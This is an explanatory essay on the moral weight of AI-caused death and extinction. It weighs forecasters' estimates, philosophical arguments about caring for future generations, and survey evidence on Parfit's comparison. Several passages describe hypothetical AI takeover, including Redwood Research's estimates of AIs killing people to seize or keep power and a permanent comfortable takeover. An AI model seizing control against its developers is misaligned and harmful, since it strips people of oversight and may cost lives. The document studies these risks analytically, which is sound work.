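If the probability is high enough, though, people can disagree about almost everything in the longtermist argument and still want to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a world in which everybody chooses to have no children can still object to being killed. They don't have to believe that humanity will settle other stars, or that the risk will fall after a time of perils. Shulman and Thornley think even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to want their government to do more, and they use the monetary value of small reductions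 in risk to estimate how much more.

Some people already think of AI as a risk to their own lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. An American man of that age has about an 8% chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over ten years, would add at least 7 percentage points. Neither figure accounts for the deaths that successful AI might prevent.

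### Death and loss of control

Many forecasts combine the risk of dying with the risk of losing power. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so one who expected AIs to take over but leave everyone alive could have given a high number. Informal estimates are even vaguer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

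Ord's 10% estimate also includes outcomes that people may survive, since his definition of existential catastrophe covers an inescapable dystopia. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as a risk of at least five billion deaths. This may overstate the risk of death if some takeovers kill few people, but it could also understate it, because extinction would kill everyone rather than 5/9 of the population.

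Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how many people would die if AIs took over against their developers' intentions. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power, or because they wanted people dead. They might also cover the Earth with so much industry that nobody could live on it. That would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to avoid it, but keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. The notes therefore give about a 70% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about humans and that this would be enough to stop industry from killing them.

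With all three dangers included, the chance of extinction given a takeover is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share killed is therefore 25% + 75% × 35%, or about half. The notes describe these numbers as very speculative, and a commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about us even a little. If they didn't, nearly everyone would die. But if the true share is between half and all, this uncertainty changes a person's risk by at most a factor of two. Forecasters disagree far more about how likely a catastrophe is.

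### Disagreement among forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on their forecasts. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.12%. Assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group's forecast implies a risk of death of about 3% per decade, which is 27 times the risk from cars. The sceptics' forecast implies about 0.016% per decade, or about a seventh of the risk from cars.

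One response is to average the two groups' estimates, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. Someone who gives the concerned experts only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the sceptics, should put the risk from AI at about 0.3% per decade, almost three times the risk from cars. It is therefore hard to dismiss the risk from AI without being very confident that the concerned experts are wrong. But averaging also lets anyone raise the result by giving an alarming number, so it matters whether there are good reasons for the estimates.

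Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the disagreement comes mostly from sincere differences in assumptions rather than self-interest. Many sceptics find it implausible that an AI would turn against people. Nielsen replies that this isn't the main danger, because a very capable AI could also help a doomsday cult design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He thinks the best sceptical answer is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey similarly expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others doubted there would be enough time if progress was fast.

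Nobody can measure this risk by counting past cases, as one can with road deaths. Axios observes that inside an AI company a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Shulman and Thornley mention evidence that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

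### Dependence on dates

A person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe depends on their age and when the catastrophe would come, as well as on how likely it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it would come in ten years, then at today's death rates the risk is 9.9% for a 20-year-old, 9.4% for a 50-year-old and 4.4% for an 80-year-old. If it would come in fifty years, the risk is 7.9% for the 20-year-old but only 0.2% for the 50-year-old and practically zero for the 80-year-old, because nearly everyone who is now 50 or older would already have died of other causes.

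Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the greatest danger from AI may be more than a decade away, in which case spreading Ord's 10% evenly over a century overstates the risk in the next ten years. But the even spread could also greatly understate that risk. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who accepts the 20% but expects human-level AI within a few years, with any catastrophe soon after, should use 20% for the coming decade. If such a catastrophe killed 5/9 of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 11%, roughly 20 times what the even spread gives.

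## Caring about descendants and the survival of humanity

Someone who is 80 today has almost no chance of dying in an AI catastrophe fifty years from now. The longtermist argument may not move them either, because they see no loss in a life that never begins. But few people in that position would be indifferent to the catastrophe. Many have grandchildren it might kill, and several philosophers think people also care about the survival of humanity itself, for reasons other than fear of their own death or the total value of possible future lives.

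The number of deaths can't fully explain why human extinction would be bad. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

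### Schell's second death

During the nuclear arms race, the American writer Jonathan Schell tried to isolate this loss by comparing two catastrophes in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive and might repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilises everyone but does them no other harm, so nobody's life is shortened, but humanity gradually dies out.

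Schell thought a nuclear war that killed everyone would cause the untimely deaths of billions and also prevent all future generations from being born. He called the loss of future generations the "second death" and thought it was in a sense even greater. He feared that the thought of billions of deaths would overwhelm people so much that they wouldn't notice this second loss.

Schell's sterilisation case resembles Parfit's childless thousand-year world, except that only Parfit's people choose their future. Some of what seems bad about mass sterilisation may therefore be harm to living people who wanted children.

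The economist Partha Dasgupta thinks the living would also be harmed because their own lives would lose value if nobody came after them. He interprets Schell as saying this in *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, Literary Hub's excerpt from a 2026 book. Schell's example was the artist, whose work needs a future audience to last. Dasgupta extends this to parents, who pass on family stories and rituals and want their children to do the same. Kant and the Russian writer Alexander Herzen thought it unfair that later generations profit from the labour of earlier ones and give nothing back. Dasgupta replies that later generations do give something back by keeping what we made and valued from disappearing when we die.

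### Scheffler's two thought experiments

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) develops this idea in detail in *The Afterlife*, whose title refers to the life of other people after our own deaths. Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks few people would say that this doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, and few would work out whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all torture before deciding how to feel. Their dismay would not depend on a calculation about the best consequences, so it differs from the reason behind the lost-future measure.

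The news would also change what people thought worth doing. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might give up, because the cure could be decades away and would help patients only briefly even if it came tomorrow. Political reformers and people planning to have children might react similarly. Scheffler is struck by the contrast with how scientists treat their own deaths. They happily work on cures they don't expect to live to see, yet the deaths of everyone else would make that work seem pointless to them.

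The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which would be horrifying by itself. Scheffler removes this complication with a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live a full life, but James imagines that people would sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler finds this plausible but isn't sure how far it would go. He assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and calls this the *afterlife conjecture*.

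He then compares the infertile world with ours, where everyone now alive will die before very long and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. If the infertile world would be a catastrophe, then in one respect the existence of strangers who haven't been conceived yet matters more to us than our own survival.

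The conjecture has exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably remain important to them. Someone playing Monopoly might also still want to put a hotel on a square, because doing so never had a purpose beyond the game.

### Whether the conjecture is true

A sceptic could attribute the despair to self-interest, since the last generation would grow old with nobody to produce food or provide medical care. Scheffler accepts that this is part of the explanation, but asks us to imagine that robots keep the last people comfortable. He finds it incredible that the last people would then be as calm about the end of humanity as people now are about their own deaths.

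The despair might also come from disappointed expectations. Most people in the novel grew up believing that humanity would continue, whereas we have always known that we ourselves will die. Scheffler doubts that growing up in the last generation would help, because he thinks such people would lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start.

Other philosophers argue that people would find enough worthwhile things to do without any future generations. If so, nobody's life would have to be worse overall, although it might still be appropriate to lament the end of humanity. This view is hard to rule out, because the evidence for Scheffler's conjecture consists of a novel and readers' guesses about how they would feel. Scheffler himself describes the conjecture as speculation. It seems most plausible for cancer research and least plausible for pleasures such as music and good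 food.

Even if people did lose heart, they could be making a mistake. Scheffler therefore separates the claim that our *attitudes* depend on believing in future generations from the claim that the *value* of our activities depends on whether those generations will exist. A drug that made people falsely believe in future generations would restore their enthusiasm, but it wouldn't make a cure for cancer any more useful. Scheffler is less certain about intellectual work such as history, which might be just as valuable in a world about to end.

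The distinction matters for AI because a catastrophe could come without warning. If an AI system killed everyone unexpectedly, nobody would have despaired beforehand about the lack of future generations. So if only people's attitudes depend on future generations, the absence of those generations would have harmed nobody. But if the value of a project depends on what happens later, the catastrophe could also ruin the life's work of a scientist who died peacefully the year before.

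### Humanity as something to preserve

Scheffler explains the importance of future generations mainly through what they do for us. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick gives a reason that doesn't depend on this. Frick considers two answers to why we should ensure humanity's survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature might be. The appropriate response to something with final value is to sustain it.

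The two answers have different implications. Someone who values the Welsh language for its own sake wants people to keep speaking it, but needn't want as many Welsh speakers as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue without seeing any reason to fill the galaxy with people. Frick can therefore agree with defenders of person-affecting views that nobody has a claim to be brought into existence and still think extinction would be a great loss.

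It is less clear what has to survive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is simply all living humans. They treat it almost as a corporate entity independent of its members, like a football club that outlasts its players.

This affects Barnett's suggestion that AIs might replace us and build a civilisation of their own. If people only want successors who share their values, human survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Scheffler considers a case like Barnett's, in which a new species of intelligent beings appears just as humans die out. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. AIs that had learned from human writing would at least have a history connected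 to ours, but that would be little comfort if they had killed us to take our place.

### Obligations to the past

Schell thought that extinction threatened the past as well as the future. A review of his book in The New Republic describes the danger as including "the memory of everything that ever was". In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the past also gives us reasons to prevent extinction. Each generation has inherited language, science and institutions, made small improvements and taught its children. Ord draws on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. If about 10,000 generations have passed on this inheritance, we may have a special reason not to be the generation that ends it.

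In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord suggests asking what a wiser humanity would do if it considered every generation, past, present and future.

An obligation to the dead avoids one difficulty with obligations to people who will never exist, because the dead were once real people with hopes. But it isn't obvious that we can still fail them, or that they would all have wanted the same thing. Many people worked for their children or their village and never thought about the species. The past also includes slavery and conquest, so inheriting something is not always a reason to pass it on.

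### If preventing lives wrongs nobody

Finneron-Burns lists four possible reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent many people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She assesses these reasons using *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Only a person can object to a rule, and only on their own behalf. People who will never exist can't object to anything, and civilisation isn't a person, so only the third and fourth reasons count. An AI company that recklessly caused everyone's death would wrong all eight billion victims, but nobody else. If everyone happily chose to have no children, extinction wouldn't necessarily wrong anybody.

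Scheffler's conjecture fits into this account. If people's lives would feel empty without a future for humanity, they can object for their own sake to anyone who takes that future away. The fourth reason would then be much weightier than it appears from a list of traumas.

Critics reply that contractualism alone doesn't rule out possible people having a claim to exist. Finneron-Burns must also assume that never existing can't harm anyone, which is one of the claims behind person-affecting views. Her conclusion covers only what people owe one another, so Frick could still be right that the end of civilisation would be a terrible loss even if it wronged nobody.

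Torres (2025) names the two sides of this disagreement in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violent deaths. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity afterwards is a separate loss. Finneron-Burns's account is an equivalence view, while Schell, Frick and Ord describe a further loss. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

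### How much the concern weighs

These reasons are not quantified, so they are hard to compare with deaths. But suppose someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about the lives of all eight billion people now living. In Parfit's comparison, they would count killing the last 1% of people as equivalent to 8.08 billion deaths, slightly more than the 7.92 billion in the first 99%. They would therefore agree with Parfit that killing the last 1% is the worse step. If they cared half as much about humanity's survival, they would consider the first 99% the greater loss.

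Even the stronger concern is far smaller than the longtermist's. Bostrom's safety project is worth 80 lives on the present-lives measure, 160 to the person in this example, and 100 million on the lost-future measure.

Whether concern for humanity's survival should grow with the size of the future depends on the reason for that concern. Ord's argument from the past rests on the length of the chain of generations behind us, so breaking it would betray our ancestors equally whether a thousand or a billion generations were still to come. If humanity has final value, a longer future might be better than a shorter one, but a larger population would not necessarily be better than a smaller one.

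Scheffler discusses a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his death. We seem to need humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die, but we don't need it to last forever.

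Scheffler can't give a reason for this attitude. He suspects that we don't know how to think about such enormous spans of time. A longtermist could take that as support, since our failure to grasp billions of years is no evidence that they are unimportant. But it also means the feelings Scheffler describes aren't evidence for Bostrom's numbers, because they support preventing extinction in the next few centuries and provide almost no evidence about the time after that.

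Schell gave the concern far more weight. He argued that we have no right to gamble with extinction, because the stake is infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinite, which makes even a small risk morally the same as a certainty. But if every nonzero risk counts as a certainty, the argument gives no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one. It therefore can't settle whether to build advanced AI, since building it carries some risk of extinction and so does refusing to build it, if it might have prevented a deadly pandemic.

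Humanity will also die out eventually, whatever we do. Scheffler cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it therefore makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later, although each generation has its own reasons to prefer later. Toby Handfield similarly thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it sooner, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. On either account, people alive now have reason to object if AI ends humanity in their time, without claiming that humanity should last as long as possible.

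### What behaviour reveals

Judging by how people act, Barnett doubts that most of them care very much about their descendants or the survival of humanity. Birth rates are falling across the world, and the US government has run up large debts for later generations to repay. People spend enormous sums on healthcare and medical research but very little on preventing extinction. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent less on reducing existential risk than on ice cream. Barnett also notes that emissions have kept rising despite concern about climate change, because people also want cheap fuel.

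One critic replied that the same test would show that people hardly care about dying of old age. Societies invest little in research on ageing itself, and many people ignore simple ways to live longer. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine already keeps old people alive, and that anti-smoking campaigns slow the damage that accumulates with age. He also predicted that people would pay a lot for a treatment that clearly worked. The critic largely accepted this, but said he had meant that people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue for at least several generations, not that they care about the world millions of years from now.

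Much of Barnett's evidence is compatible with that more modest concern. A couple who have one child, or none, may assume that other people will have children. Dasgupta warns that if everyone reasoned this way there would be no next generation, but the couple may still care whether there is one. Public debt is ambiguous too, because voters may expect their descendants to be richer and better able to pay. And governments do plan for the distant future in some cases, such as storing nuclear waste safely for centuries. Barnett's evidence is stronger against the idea that voters give distant generations anything like equal weight, since governments spend far more on people alive today than on any such long-term plan.

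Scheffler offers another explanation for why the concern is hard to see. We know that we will die, so we are familiar with our fear of death, but we take humanity's survival for granted and so rarely discover how much we rely on it. He also distinguishes depending on future generations from being motivated to help them. A person who has never given money to prevent human extinction might still lose their sense of purpose if humanity were about to end.

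Low spending on extinction risk is especially weak evidence that people don't care about posterity. Extinction would also kill the people who decide how much to spend, so the same reasoning would imply that they don't care about staying alive. The simpler explanations are that many people don't believe the danger is real, and that those who do may hope somebody else will pay. Fitch raises this collective-action problem with Ord, who adds that most of the people affected by today's decisions can't vote, usually because they haven't been born.

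A better test would separate people's concern for humanity's survival from their concern for their own survival. Scheffler mentions a choice, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives long after you, or live to old age and humanity dies when you do. Nobody faces this choice, so the closest available evidence comes from surveys that ask people why they think extinction would be bad.

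## Which outcomes each measure ranks as worst

Killing everyone is the worst of the five outcomes in the table below under the present-lives measure, the lost-future measure and concern for humanity's survival. How much worse it is, and the order of the other four, differs among the three. The table assumes that 8.2 billion people are alive today and that 10^16 more could live later, which is Bostrom's figure for a humanity that stays on Earth for a billion years. It counts lives lost relative to a world in which people live about as long as they do now and all later generations are born. The middle column is for someone who cares as much about humanity's survival as about the lives of everyone now alive. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

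| Outcome | Present-lives measure | Present lives plus humanity's survival | Lost-future measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills 80% of people and humanity recovers | 6.56 billion | 6.56 billion | 6.56 billion |
| AI kills everyone | 8.2 billion | 16.4 billion | 10^16 |
| AI kills nobody but makes everyone infertile | 0 | 8.2 billion | 10^16 |
| AI kills nobody but takes control forever, and humans live comfortably | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10^16 |
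| Nobody ever builds superintelligence, people die at today's rates and humanity continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Killing 80% of people or all of them

On the present-lives measure, extinction is 1.25 times as bad as killing 80% of people (8.2 billion deaths compared with 6.56 billion). On the lost-future measure, it is about 1.5 million times as bad. The difference comes from the last 1.64 billion people, as it does in Parfit's comparison of two wars. Their deaths account for a fifth of the loss from extinction if only living people count, and more than 99.9999% of it if their descendants count too. For the person in the middle column, extinction is 2.5 times as bad as killing 80% of people.

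The ratio of 1.5 million depends on humanity lasting a billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, surviving this century would be worth about 41 billion lives. Extinction would then be only about six times as bad as killing 80% of people.

How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people also depends on whether the survivors are certain to recover. If there were a 1% chance that they never did, the expected loss from the smaller catastrophe would be 10^14 future lives, and extinction would be only 100 times as bad. Even a one-in-1.5-million chance of permanent collapse would double the smaller catastrophe's expected loss. So on the lost-future measure, the survivors' prospects can matter far more than the number of dead. A disaster that killed 90% of people and was certain to end in recovery would be much less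 bad than one that killed 10% and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently ending civilisation.

### Yudkowsky's deleted remark

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, gave an example of ranking outcomes by lost future value in March 2023. He had argued in *Time* magazine that governments should ban large AI training runs worldwide and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. The Taipei Times reports that when a Twitter user asked how many people could die to prevent the creation of dangerous AI, Yudkowsky answered that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He added that they would need a sustainable food supply.

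Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people. If 40,000 people survived a catastrophe, extinction would be only 0.0005% worse on the present-lives measure. On the lost-future measure, extinction would be more than a million times as bad as that catastrophe, provided the survivors recovered.

Yudkowsky deleted the post because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. He clarified that he had meant in the article that countries should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. This clarification doesn't withdraw the claim that near-extinction is far better than extinction.

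That claim would be less controversial if AI were certain to kill everyone, because any war with survivors would then be the better outcome even on the present-lives measure. The two measures can rank the outcomes differently when the danger is uncertain. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to stop it is a war that would certainly kill 80% of people. The war would kill 6.56 billion people to prevent an expected 4.1 billion deaths, so someone counting only the living should reject it. On the lost-future measure, the war would save an expected 5 × 10^15 lives. Torres, quoted in the Taipei Times, thinks longtermism is dangerous because a future of nearly infinite value can seem to justify almost any means of reaching it. Here again, a longtermist who refuses to start such a war needs a separate moral rule against it.

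### Infertility without deaths

Mass infertility changes rank the most between the columns. On the lost-future measure, it is almost exactly as bad as killing everyone, because the 10^16 future people never exist in either case. Killing all 8.2 billion living people would add less than one part in a million to that loss.

The present-lives measure can count harms to living people other than early death. If it counted only early deaths, it would rank killing one person as worse than making everyone infertile, which hardly anyone would accept. Universal infertility would deprive many people of children they wanted, and they might lose heart in the way Scheffler describes. If these harms halved the value of everyone's remaining life, they would be equivalent to 4.1 billion deaths. Universal infertility would be worse than killing 80% of people only if it destroyed more than 80% of the value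 of everyone's remaining life.

The person in the middle column ranks infertility second, ahead of killing 80% of people, because they count the end of humanity as equal to losing 8.2 billion lives. Someone who gave it less than 80% of that weight would reverse the order, unless they also counted the harm to people who wanted children.

This reversal holds even if humanity's future is short. If preventing a good life is as bad as ending one, a single further generation of 8.2 billion people is enough to make universal infertility worse than 6.56 billion deaths. Someone who expects humanity to last only another century or so can therefore agree with longtermists about which outcome is worse, because a billion-year future changes only how much worse it is.

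### Permanent loss of control

An AI takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable would cause no early deaths. People might resent having no say in how the world was run, and the present-lives measure can include that harm. But if the AIs also cured diseases and slowed ageing, living people could gain more than they lost. The takeover could then be the best of the five outcomes for them, better than one where humans stayed in charge and died at the usual age.

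Where AI rule ranks on the lost-future measure depends on what makes the future valuable. If only the number of good lives matters, and the AIs let a billion people at a time live well on Earth for a billion years, none of the 10^16 lives is lost. But if humanity can never again choose its own direction, it may have lost the potential that Ord's definition is meant to protect. Even if this made the future only 1% less valuable, the loss would equal 10^14 lives, about 15,000 times as bad as killing 80% of people. If AI rule made the future 1% better, the gain would be just as large. Nobody can judge the quality of a billion years of AI rule to within 1%, so it is hard to have much confidence in this part of the ranking.

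A comfortable takeover is clearly better than infertility for someone who cares mainly that humanity continues, because people would still have descendants and pass things on to them. Whether that person would consider the takeover a loss at all depends on what they want to preserve. The species and its languages would survive, but people who value the long human effort to build a just world might think that effort had ended once humans could no longer decide anything important.

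The same uncertainty about value affects the table's figure for killing everyone, which assumes that nothing worthwhile replaces us. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres quotes a later remark by Yudkowsky. If sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, Yudkowsky said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He also said that we don't face this choice. Torres takes the remark as evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't really care whether our species survives. The remark does show that he cares more about what kind of minds inherit the future than about whether they are human. But it doesn't support building superintelligence now, because he expects the resulting AIs to care about nothing worthwhile.

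### Ordinary ageing as a catastrophe

The table scores a world without superintelligence as zero because it treats today's lifespans as normal, even though everyone now alive dies in that world too. In the discussion of *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett coins the word "shumanity" for all humans now alive and uses "humanity" for all humans who could ever exist. In the normal course of events, shumanity dies out within about a century, while humanity continues because new people are born.

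Barnett uses this distinction to question why replacement by AI would be so much worse than replacement by our grandchildren. In both cases one group of intelligent beings disappears and another carries on civilisation. He considers the deaths of living people a terrible loss in both cases, and argues that people worried about extinction tend to overlook this loss when its cause is old age.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar point in response to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day without it, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues here from a person-affecting perspective, unlike in his earlier work on astronomical numbers of future lives.

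Deaths from old age count as a loss in this comparison only if superintelligence could have prevented or postponed them. Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years. Suppose safe superintelligence would raise it to 200. Each person would then lose 200 years if everyone were killed today, and 160 years if superintelligence were never built. On the present-lives measure, ordinary ageing would therefore be 80% as bad as extinction.

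It would also be exactly as bad as a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, if the survivors soon built safe superintelligence and lived for 200 years. Four-fifths of people would lose 200 years and the rest would lose nothing, so the average loss would again be 160 years. If the new medicine gave people more than 200 years, ageing would be worse than the catastrophe, and Bostrom assumes about 1,400. If the survivors aged as people do now, the catastrophe would be worse than ageing, because the dead would lose the ordinary years as well.

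People may reasonably refuse to treat these losses as equal. Someone murdered at 30 loses decades they had planned for, while someone who dies at 85 because a treatment was never invented loses years they never expected to have. Anyone who gives much less weight to the second kind of loss will still see a world without superintelligence as far better than one in which AI kills most people. The conclusion that ageing is a catastrophe also depends on superintelligence delivering the medicine. If it added only a few years to people's lives, never building it would be a minor loss to people alive today.

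The lost-future measure counts no loss when one generation replaces another, because the number of future lives stays the same. It can still count never building superintelligence as a disaster if humans couldn't settle other stars without it. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives is a hundred million times as large as the 10^16 that might live on Earth. If superintelligence were the only way to reach the larger number, giving it up forever would lose nearly as much as extinction. MIRI campaigns for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, but its 2024 communications strategy says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely.

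The two measures therefore differ most over whether a long delay in building superintelligence is as bad as never building it. For almost everyone alive today, superintelligence that arrives in a hundred years is no better than superintelligence that never arrives. On the lost-future measure, never building it is a disaster but a hundred-year delay is not.

A world without superintelligence fares better when judged by humanity's survival than by any other measure. People die, but their children and grandchildren carry on. One commenter told Barnett that ageing differs from an AI takeover because the next generation shares our genes, our culture and most of our values, and because we inherited obligations to it from earlier generations. Barnett replied that human data will shape AIs too. That would not make AIs descendants of people alive today.

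In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett distinguishes three moral perspectives: preserving the human species, maximising total welfare, and benefiting people who now exist. He finds the first the least compelling and uses a thought experiment to argue that most people would agree. In one world, everyone now alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone now alive gets two brutal years and dies in pain, and completely different humans replace them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first world, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

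He is probably right, but the choice doesn't show that people care little about humanity's survival. People in the first world also get a century of happiness instead of two years of misery, and the humans in the second are strangers rather than anyone's descendants. Even the person in the middle column might choose the first world, because 98 extra years in utopia could easily be worth more to 8.2 billion people than the lives they have left today.

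## How the public judges extinction and near-extinction

Barnett was guessing what most people would choose. Psychologists have asked several thousand people, mostly in Britain and the United States, to make similar choices, and the answers give some idea of which measure people use when nobody has explained either one.

Schubert and two colleagues at Oxford, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, published the best-known experiments in 2019. They first checked whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad". On average, the participants also rated funding work to prevent extinction as somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.4 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4).

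### Parfit's question with 80% dead

In the main experiment, Schubert and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British people to answer one of five versions of Parfit's question. The basic version had three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers avoided Parfit's word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, left the cause of the catastrophe open, and lowered the smaller death toll from Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

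Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The 83% who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst were then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Only 23% of them chose the second difference, so Parfit's prediction was correct.

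The first step is worse on the present-lives measure, and the second is worse on the lost-future measure if the survivors would probably recover and have a good future.

The other four versions tested why so few people chose the second step. Two made the immediate harm less upsetting, one by replacing the people with zebras and the other by making the people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. In the last version, any survivors would rebuild and humanity would then live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way".

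Schubert and his colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. The table gives the share of people who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
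| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). That matters because sterilisation is a better test than zebras of whether immediate deaths distract people from the future. The zebra result may instead arise because people care about zebras mainly as a species and about humans mainly as individuals.

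Someone who counted only living people would choose the first step in all four versions about humans, including the utopian one, because four-fifths of the harm to living people comes from that step. Yet the share choosing the second step was higher in the utopian version than in the basic one, by 53 percentage points in Britain and 48 in the United States. About half of respondents therefore seem to care enough about a wonderful future to change their answer, but don't expect one when the question doesn't mention it.

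The percentages omit everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. Counting all of them as not choosing the second step lowers the British share to 19% in the basic version and 67% in the utopian one, so the omission doesn't explain the effect.

### Oxford students and people committed to reducing existential risk

Among 196 Oxford students, 37% chose the second step in the basic version and 77% in the utopian one. A third of the students given the basic version had ranked the outcomes in some other order, compared with 15% of those given the utopian version. When an audience member asked about people who gave other rankings after a talk, Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, advised against reading much into their answers, since online surveys always attract some baffling ones. That is probably right for most of them, but carelessness wouldn't explain why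 such rankings were half as common among students given the utopian version. Some people may have meant their answers, for example because they thought the world would be better off with far fewer people.

The researchers also used an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 95% chose the second step in the utopian version (35 of 37 people), and 86% chose it even in the basic version (24 of 28), where they weren't told that the future would be good.

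Schubert and his colleagues suggest that seeing extinction as uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. But readers of an effective altruism newsletter have often met Parfit's argument before, so some may have come to this view only after joining the cause. Given Alexander's argument, the result also doesn't show that they would lose interest in AI safety if they counted only harm to people alive today.

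### How likely people think extinction is, and why they mind

Parfit's question is only about badness. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked how likely extinction is and how much society should do about it. Their five studies ran between July 2022 and March 2024 and included 2,004 Americans and 143 people in China.

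In the three studies that included the question, 66% to 70% of participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The rest chose "neither good nor bad". Schubert's participants didn't have that option, which may be why more of them called extinction bad.

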